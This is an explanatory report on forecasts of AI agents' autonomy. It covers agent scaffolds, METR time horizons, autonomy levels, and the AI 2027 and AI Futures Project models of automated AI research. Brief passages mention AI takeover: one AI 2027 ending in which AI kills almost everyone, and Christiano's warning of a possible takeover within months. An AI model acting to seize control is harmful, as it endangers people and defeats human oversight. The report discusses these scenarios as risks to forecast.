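# Forecasts of AI agents' autonomy and human-like reasoning over the next decade, and the evidence behind them

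## What is being forecast

An AI agent is a language model working inside software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict what comes next. Forecasts about agents are estimates of how much of the work that people now do at a computer, from fixing a program to running a research project, agents will be able to finish on their own by the mid-2030s, and whether they will reason as people do while doing it. These forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about the evidence and partly because they disagree about what the terms mean. "Autonomy" and "human-like reasoning" each cover several things, and an agent can have a lot of one and very little of another.

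### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or visit a website, and it keeps nothing between calls. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, gives it tools, a memory and a loop that calls it repeatedly so that it can act over many steps.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies without requesting a tool.

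The growing prompt is also the agent's memory. Every model has a context window, the most text it can handle in one call, and a long job can fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the full record with a shorter version. From then on, the agent works partly from that version and may have to look up again whatever it left out.

Scaffolds can be far more elaborate than this. In August 2026 a team of agents running Claude, Anthropic's model, produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The scaffold drew on Prove2Me, a platform described by DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The platform tracks which theorems depend on which, so many agents can work on different branches at once. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that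 a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. A forecast about agents is therefore partly a forecast about scaffolds, which can improve while the model stays the same.

The models have also changed. Early ones answered at once, whereas recent ones first write out a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. This change comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model makes many attempts, writing out its working each time, and a program marks the final answers. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and that of failed ones less likely. Nobody has to specify how to solve the problem. If splitting the problem into steps or rechecking a doubtful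 line leads to the right answer more often, training reinforces these methods and the working grows longer.

A passage from the eighth day of the Fermat run is an example of such working. The model's text first gave the value of a whole number needed for a test case as 1. It then compared that value with a standard formula, noted that they did not match, cited another fact and gave 2 instead.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any chain of thought. Under that restriction, models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 50% success only on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best recent models, with a chain of thought and tools, finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The two figures come from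 different models and different tasks, so their ratio means little, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

This kind of training needs tasks whose results can be graded. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that any task a computer can grade automatically can become training material, and that AI companies train on such material extensively. In these checkable tasks, a program can quickly tell right from wrong. In a judgement task, only an expert can assess the result, or success shows much later. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work to which reinforcement learning is hard to apply. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether the skill models gain on checkable tasks carries over to judgement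 tasks.

### Three things called autonomy

People who call one agent more autonomous than another may mean that it can finish harder tasks without a person stepping in, runs for longer unattended, or has permission to do more without asking.

Running time is the easiest to observe and the least informative, because agents can run for days largely unattended whether they succeed or fail. Bottleneck Labs, a small company, reports in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) that it gave seven agents each $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned no revenue. Almost all of them spent most of the time in sleep loops they had set themselves, and one slept for more than 40 hours at a stretch. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a larger test in which the research group Andon Labs gave newer models bank accounts and payment systems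 but no human help. All 15 businesses lost money, and the model with the best average result lost $89 per business without making a sale. The Fermat agents, by contrast, ran for eleven days and finished one of the hardest formal proofs ever attempted. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

What an agent is permitted to do is a design decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates the levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the model, tools and computer the same at every level.

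| Level | User's role | How the request proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over at any point. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user which literature to explore further. The user can comment or pause it, but cannot take control. |
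| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a decision signed off, for example over a password or the format of the report. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can watch a log and has an emergency off-switch. |

Scales of this kind are older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces them back to a ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment and to the levels of driving automation.

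Permission may not be independent of ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier scheme, by Morris and colleagues, in which more capable AI makes higher levels of autonomy possible. The two positions are compatible if ability sets the maximum autonomy and people choose a level below it, and the best usage data fit that reading. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work also lengthened smoothly from autumn 2025 to early January 2026, with no jump at each new model, before shrinking somewhat. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them. The company sells agents and so has an interest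 in that conclusion, which rests mostly on one product for programmers, but the smooth trend is hard to explain by ability alone.

Most forecasts of autonomy predict how difficult a task agents will be able to finish acceptably without help. They don't predict whether organizations will let agents do that work alone. A bank, for example, might keep an agent at autonomy level 3 for years after it could have worked at level 5.

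### Three senses of human-like reasoning

The weakest sense of "human-like reasoning" is matching people's results. A pocket calculator does this when it gives the same total for a restaurant bill as a careful waiter.

In a stronger sense, reasoning is human-like only if it uses processes similar to a person's. A calculator and a waiter can reach the same total for a bill, but the calculator does it by switching circuits between two states, while the waiter adds up columns and carries the one. Equal results are therefore poor evidence of equal processes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents that succeed in its tests typically take fewer actions than people do, because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it piece by piece, and because they have less to look up.

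The third sense is learning and adapting to new problems as people do. A waiter on the first evening at a new restaurant does not know the menu or the table numbers and makes mistakes, but has stopped making them by the end of the week. An agent could match an experienced waiter's results and still lack this ability if it began each evening from the same starting point. The third sense probably matters more than the second for a forecast of autonomy, because an employer may not care how an agent arrives at a result but will care whether it can cope with a situation nobody prepared it for.

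### The time horizon

Many forecasts rest on a single measure of difficulty, the time horizon. This is the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR, which introduced the measure, gives the same tasks to skilled people and to agents. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, describes tasks of different lengths. Picking out which of a few files probably holds a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its internal table of word codes takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

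Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, which means it had about an even chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person that long. The figure measures task difficulty, though people often take it to mean that the agent works alone for nearly five hours. When the agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the person would be. At the time of Opus 4.5, only about one stretch of work in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes.

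The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour task is one that a newly hired person or a freelancer could do in two hours; someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

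### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of when agents will first reach some milestone spreads probability over many years. For example, a forecaster might assign a 3% chance to 2027, 8% to 2028, 11% to 2029, 9% to 2030, 7% to 2031, and 6% each to 2032 and 2033. The forecaster might then spread another 40% thinly across the years from 2034 to 2055 and leave the last 10% for "later or never".

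The most likely year, or mode, is 2029, which has the tallest pile. Counting chips from the left gives the percentiles. The tenth chip lies in 2028, the 10th percentile, so the forecaster sees only about one chance in ten that the milestone comes by then. The fiftieth lies in 2033, the median, so the milestone is as likely to come by the end of that year as after it. The ninetieth lies in 2055. Newspapers could correctly report this forecast as either "2029" or "2033", although even 2029 has only an 11% chance.

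The mode falls before the median because a milestone can't arrive earlier than today, but it can be delayed without limit. Uncertainty about growth rates stretches the later side further. If a milestone is ten doublings of the time horizon away and each doubling takes six months, it is five years off. Halving the doubling time to three months brings the milestone two and a half years closer, while doubling it to twelve months delays the milestone by five years. Real models can be very sensitive to such assumptions. METR notes that in one well-known forecast, by the AI Futures Project, a single parameter governing how quickly later doublings shorten can move the arrival of an AI that takes over a leading company's programming from 2028 to 2050.

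Measurements can be lopsided in the same way. The 95% confidence interval around the Opus 4.5 figure runs from 1 hour 49 minutes, three hours below the central estimate, to 20 hours 25 minutes, more than fifteen hours above it. A forecast that starts from such a number has this uncertainty in addition to any from its assumptions about growth.

Some forecasters expect AI to automate research and office work within a few years, while others expect steady growth to lead to broad automation in the 2030s. Still others think autonomy will come slowly or will need methods that do not yet exist.

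## The view that AI will automate research and office work within a few years

Most forecasters who hold this view expect AI to master programming first, rather than learn one profession after another. They expect AI companies to then use automated programmers to speed up their own research, leading to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. If they are right, how soon AI can take over an accountant's job depends more on how soon agents can run an AI laboratory than on how well today's agents keep accounts.

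### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the argument. It is a fictional scenario that follows a company called OpenBrain month by month from mid-2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario, has published revised forecasts since.

By early 2026 in the story, AI assistants speed up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for turning computing power into capable AI, accounts for about half of all AI progress by the story's estimate, and more computing power accounts for the rest. In January 2027 a new model triples the pace. It nearly matches the best people at building and running experiments, but it is only as good as a scientist in the company's bottom quarter at deciding which experiments to run. In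 March its successor becomes a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. By June the company makes a year's algorithmic progress every month, and most of its human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. In July it sells a cheaper version that is still better than its typical employee, and office work outside the company starts to change. By December AI is far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

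The story then splits into two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and keeps control. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, so many of its details are individually unlikely. The year in the title was the one the authors thought most likely for this kind of AI to arrive, though their median estimates were later.

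The scenario's date for the superhuman coder came from METR's time horizon. Its explanatory notes, which a forum user named Manuel reposted with permission, give a starting horizon of 30 minutes and estimate that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a little over a year, at 80% success. Going from 30 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours is a 4,000-fold increase, or about 12 doublings. At a steady four months each, 12 doublings take four years and end in 2029. But the notes assume that each doubling is 15% easier than the one before. If that means 15% quicker, they take about 23 months and end in early 2027.

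Assuming superexponential growth cuts the forecast wait by about half. The authors gave three reasons for this assumption. First, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for people than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Second, AI would already be doing part of the research by then. Third, the horizon had grown faster since 2024 than before. None of these reasons shows that the figure should be 15%, and the authors' median forecasts for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from 2028 to 2030.

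### From programming to everything else

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why they expect programming to be automated first. AI research consists of choosing experiments and carrying them out. Carrying them out is mostly programming, which is largely a checkable task in this report's terms, with plenty of training data and a quick way to tell good work from bad. Choosing them takes what AI researchers call research taste, the skill of picking directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This is a judgement task, with slow feedback and much less training data.

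A superhuman coder therefore speeds up research far less than it speeds up coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster. The company must still wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next, and these steps become the bottleneck. They estimate that research overall becomes five times faster.

For each milestone after that, they estimated how long people would take to reach the next one without AI or extra computing power, and then how much the AI available at the time would shorten that period.

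| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed-up of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human one | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence, vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

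Four years of human work would take just under ten months at a constant five times the normal speed. In the simulation it takes about four months, because the speed-up rises from 5 towards 25 along the way. This acceleration is how more than a century of human research fits into roughly a year.

The central figures have very wide ranges. For the step estimated at 95 years, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

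Much depends on the first step, from coding to research. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one. They gave a 25% chance that it would only need new training tasks, which people could build in one to four years, and a 30% chance that those tasks would also require much more computing power. They gave the remaining 30% to a gap that only new science could close, for instance because research requires learning from far fewer examples than current methods need. Even then, they expected people to close the gap in years rather than decades, because many similar barriers had fallen in the previous ten years.

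### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the group replaced these calculations with a single model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model tracks three milestones that now appear in most of the group's forecasts.

An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, an AI qualifies if, using 5% of the company's computing power, it could do as much coding as the company's human programmers do without AI. This is a lower bar than the 2025 definition of a superhuman coder, which also required the AI to be 30 times faster than the best human.

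The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The milestone that matters for office work is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's test is whether such an AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. Because the test measures what an AI could do, a TED-AI could exist for some time before many offices changed.

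The model's basic quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles its training compute and finds a method that needs half as much computing for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

The model then needs an anchor, the level of effective compute at which AC arrives, which nobody can observe. In December 2025 the group estimated it by extending METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the horizon an AC would need, but they had little idea what that horizon was. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether an AC would need one of a hundred years.

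Before the anchor is reached, AI takes over coding task by task, and the share it can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The tasks people still do slow down the rest. Adding coders also brings diminishing returns, so under the default settings a hundredfold increase in coding labour counts as only about a tenfold speed-up. Experiments need both coding labour and computing power, and a shortage of either limits how many the company can run.

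Research taste determines how much the company gains from each experiment. A top researcher, in the model's default setting, gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as a median one. AI taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces each human researcher whose taste it surpasses. Taste multiplied by the number of experiments gives research effort, R, which improves the efficiency of the software, S:

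growth rate of S = R / S^β

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves its growth rate unless research effort also doubles. Better software raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and research taste. These improvements raise research effort, which in turn makes the software better.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on whether improving taste raises research effort faster than the problems get harder. It does if m, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, is greater than β. Better taste alone then makes each round of progress quicker than the last. With Lifland's settings, this happened in 38% of the simulations. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving. AI can still reach superintelligence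 in such cases as computing power grows, but more slowly. The group's simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives.

Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the group calls the rest intuitive guesses. It also describes the step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else as very rough, and that step is the least secure part of the model for forecasting office work.

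The model has no term for whether AI reasons as people do. Kokotajlo discusses the question separately and regards two missing abilities as plausible obstacles: learning continually on the job and learning from little data. Both belong to the third sense of human-like reasoning, which is learning and adapting to new problems as people do. But Kokotajlo isn't sure that automating AI research requires either. Companies could train models on far more varied and much longer tasks, and could pool what thousands of working agents learn, so that no single agent would need to learn as efficiently as a person. Once AI had sped up research, it could also help find any methods still missing, so on this view automated research may itself lead to human-like learning.

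### The uplift model, worked through

By August 2026 the group preferred coding uplift to the time horizon as an anchor for its forecasts. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they found it much easier to say what uplift an AC would bring than what time horizon it would have.

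They also offered a simple model that anyone can check by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, and assumes that it grows exponentially. The model needs three numbers, and Kokotajlo's median estimates for them were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when AC arrives.

- Uplift minus 1 is now 2 − 1 = 1.
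- At AC it will be 20 − 1 = 19, so it must grow 19-fold.
- Growing 19-fold takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings.
- At 5 months each, that is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

The present uplift of 2 is a compromise between widely differing estimates. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put the figure at 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. AI probably helps more with coding than with the rest of that work.

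The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecast adjusts this to about 3.5 months because the model that Anthropic's staff had by then, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months in deference to colleagues who suspected slower growth. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but that would not change the trend much unless the exaggeration was itself growing.

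Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the date. If AC needs an uplift of 32, the median figure in the full model, it arrives only about four months later. If today's uplift is really 4, AC arrives in September 2027, and if it is 1.04, which is almost no help, AC arrives in spring 2030. A doubling time of 3.5 months gives November 2027, and one of 10 months gives early 2030. Even fairly pessimistic inputs give dates within four years as long as growth stays exponential until AC arrives, so that assumption is a better target for criticism than any of the three inputs.

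The forecasters also used revenue to estimate when AC would arrive. The leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining models' scores on many benchmarks. The forecasters extended this relationship to the revenue they expected a company to have when it first achieved AC. Time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

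After adjusting the full model's output by judgement, the authors gave these dates for AC, on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

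Although these three people share a model and most of their evidence, their median forecasts differ by more than two years and their 90th percentiles by four decades.

### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, the group published much shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The SAR forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, though the group urges companies and governments to slow it substantially.

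The largest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. From this the group worked out that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since more productive employees still have to wait for computing power.

The group then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

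| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs |
| Extend the growth of the uplift that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
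| Extend the growth in how much uplift each additional ECI point brings | December 2027 if self-reported uplift is accurate, July 2027 if all meaningful automation came in the past 12 months |
| Apply a simple model by Tom Davidson, who studies AI-driven acceleration, on the condition that better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

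Three projections leave out further acceleration from automation: the straight-line extension of taste, the extension of reported uplift, and the one based on Anthropic's automation figures. Their dates are therefore too late if the theory behind the forecast is sound. Relying on self-reported uplift could instead make the dates too early, which the group acknowledges for the mid-2028 figure.

The February 2027 result deserves less weight than its precision suggests. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Filtering therefore keeps only a few unusual runs from a model that had just failed to predict the speed-up. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, SAR arrived later. The group published several hypotheses about what the model had got wrong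 but reached no strong conclusion.

The methods are also not independent. Several draw on Anthropic's own figures or on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so an error in either would shift several of the dates together. But the methods use different quantities, and none of them puts SAR later than mid-2028.

The evidence for TED-AI is thinner. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's assessment concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on what happens afterwards. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly master other work, because it would still need data from fields outside AI, which takes time to collect. People who held this view in October had no reason to change it in November. I think their objection identifies the main weakness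 in the forecast for office work, as opposed to research.

### Others who expect it soon

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra drew a similar conclusion from the same assessment a few days before the AI Futures Project did. She argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

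*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. Christiano is warning about what could happen by late 2027 and gives no median date for any level of ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development.

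By the time *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. AGI loosely means AI that can do almost everything a human mind can, but definitions vary enough to shift a forecast by years.

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, which would be late 2028 to late 2029. Shane Legg, another co-founder, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. According to Digg, on 25 November 2026 Legg provisionally put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. That figure is at the top of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI, but Minimal AGI is much easier to achieve, since an AI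 could match a typical person at most tasks and still fall well short of the best experts.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, within a year or so of the AI Futures Project's dates for SAR. This goal shows where OpenAI intends to direct its effort, but it is not a forecast, because a company may set a goal that it has only a modest chance of reaching.

Anthropic predicts "powerful AI" by early 2027, the earliest date given by any of the large AI companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term for AI smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it should have been more precise and included intermediate predictions that outsiders could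 check.

Hassabis, Legg, OpenAI and Anthropic all have a commercial stake in such forecasts, because investors, customers and recruits are more likely to commit to a company that seems close to AGI. They also work with models that outsiders have not seen, so their forecasts may draw on evidence that others lack. The AI Futures Project does not sell AI models, but it campaigns for a pause, and forecasting an early date makes a pause seem more urgent.

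## The view that steady growth leads to broad automation in the 2030s

AI companies' computing power and the efficiency of their software both grow several-fold a year. If that growth continues, or even slows somewhat, AI could take over nearly all AI research in the early 2030s and much other office work later, without the runaway feedback loop in *AI 2027*. Forecasters who expect this accept that AI speeds up its own development, but they think shortages of human labour and computing power will keep the effect modest for years.

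### A model with eight parameters

The clearest version of this view in numbers is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note that Thomas Kwa published in February 2026. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, and cut it down to 8. The simpler model forecasts f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do:

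f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

C is computing power and S is software efficiency, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and v sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute.

A second equation describes how software improves:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

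L is human labour. If AI does three quarters of the tasks, people can work only on the remaining quarter, so each of those tasks gets four times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra computing power help. As in the AI Futures Model, β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Improvement in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
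| Share of tasks AI could do, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Rise in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1, with labour making up 12% to 35% of the total |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly, from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |

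A rough calculation from the middle of these ranges shows where the date comes from:

- AI must go from doing 37.5% of the tasks to doing 99%. On the S-shaped curve, that takes about a 2-million-fold rise in effective compute.
- Effective compute grows 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year.
- At that rate, a 2-million-fold rise takes about 5.7 years, which ends in autumn 2031.

The full simulation has its median in the middle or second half of 2032, largely because computing power grows more slowly after 2029.

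Growth does not become explosive because α, the exponent on labour, is small. When AI does 99% of the tasks, human labour counts as a hundred times as much, but that multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5. Growth in computing power contributes much more. Even so, in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

Kwa deliberately made several assumptions conservative. AI never does quite all of the work, extra effort on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, and the model leaves out superexponential growth in time horizons and superhuman research taste. But the model is less conservative in assuming that enough computing power can make up for almost any shortage of labour, which the AI Futures Model doesn't allow.

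The date depends mostly on β and v. Raising β to 0.9 delays 99% automation only to 2034. Slow automation can delay it further, into 2036, if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold rise in effective compute. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That conclusion is too strong, because a 37-fold rise is well within Kwa's own range. The inputs are also educated guesses, and the model can't be tested against past data because AI automated so little research before 2025.

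Evidence since February, however, suggests that Kwa's model may underestimate the pace of progress. With mid-range inputs, the model implies that AI was making research about 1.2 times as fast by November 2026. The AI Futures Project's estimate for that month was 1.7 times, which Kwa's model can reach only if nearly every input is at the fast end of its range. Either that estimate is too high or the model's assumptions were too conservative.

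### How one assumption moves a forecast by two decades

Kwa objects to the 33-parameter model mainly because it is sensitive to one number, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Changing this number can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049.

Suppose AC is 30 doublings away. With a factor of 1, which is plain exponential growth, every doubling takes the same effort, so the total is 30 times the effort of the first. With a factor of 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less effort than the last, so the total is less than 10 times the effort of the first, and it would stay below 10 times however many doublings were needed. A small change in the factor therefore makes a large difference if AC is many doublings away, and nobody knows how many remain.

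Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the factor, and would rather measure uplift. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the note doubts that measuring uplift would narrow the uncertainty much. Another suggests that the growth in uplift since 2025 may already be evidence against the 2049 date. Both points seem fair. Estimates of current uplift differ widely, but the AI Futures Project still came to prefer uplift to the time horizon.

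### Why growth might ease

The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and has doubled roughly every four months since. Some forecasters regard the faster pace as a one-off gain from reinforcement learning. A company that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold by raising its total budget by 9%. Once the share is 30%, another tenfold increase would require nearly quadrupling the total budget. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total computing power, and by this argument the doubling time returns to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

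Such a slowdown would not undo the earlier gain. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons would be about ten times longer than under the old trend, or about two years ahead of it. METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's pace shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) model an agent's time horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from training it to reason, each following its own S-curve. They prove that when several S-curves rise one after another, their product keeps growing rapidly until the last one flattens. In their model, exponential growth would continue only as long as researchers keep finding new methods.

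Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that it had passed its steepest point in June 2025. An S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and two months later GPT-5 had a horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly be much above four and a half hours. Newer models have exceeded that limit, finishing tasks that take a person a working week. The argument about new methods is harder to dismiss. In the two-part version, reasoning doesn't reach its steepest point until June 2026, and the paper was meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rival forecast.

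Computing power could also become scarcer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, begin with two assumptions: the time horizon depends on effective compute, and software improves at a rate set by the computing power available for experiments. Both the time horizon and computing power grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive a simple rule:

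growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing power

If growth in computing power halves, the doubling time for time horizons rises from seven months to fourteen. Adding human researchers to the equations barely changes this, as time-horizon growth then falls by about 45% instead of 50%. But this rule assumes that better software alone can't cause an acceleration, so it leaves out the mechanism that matters most to the AI Futures Project.

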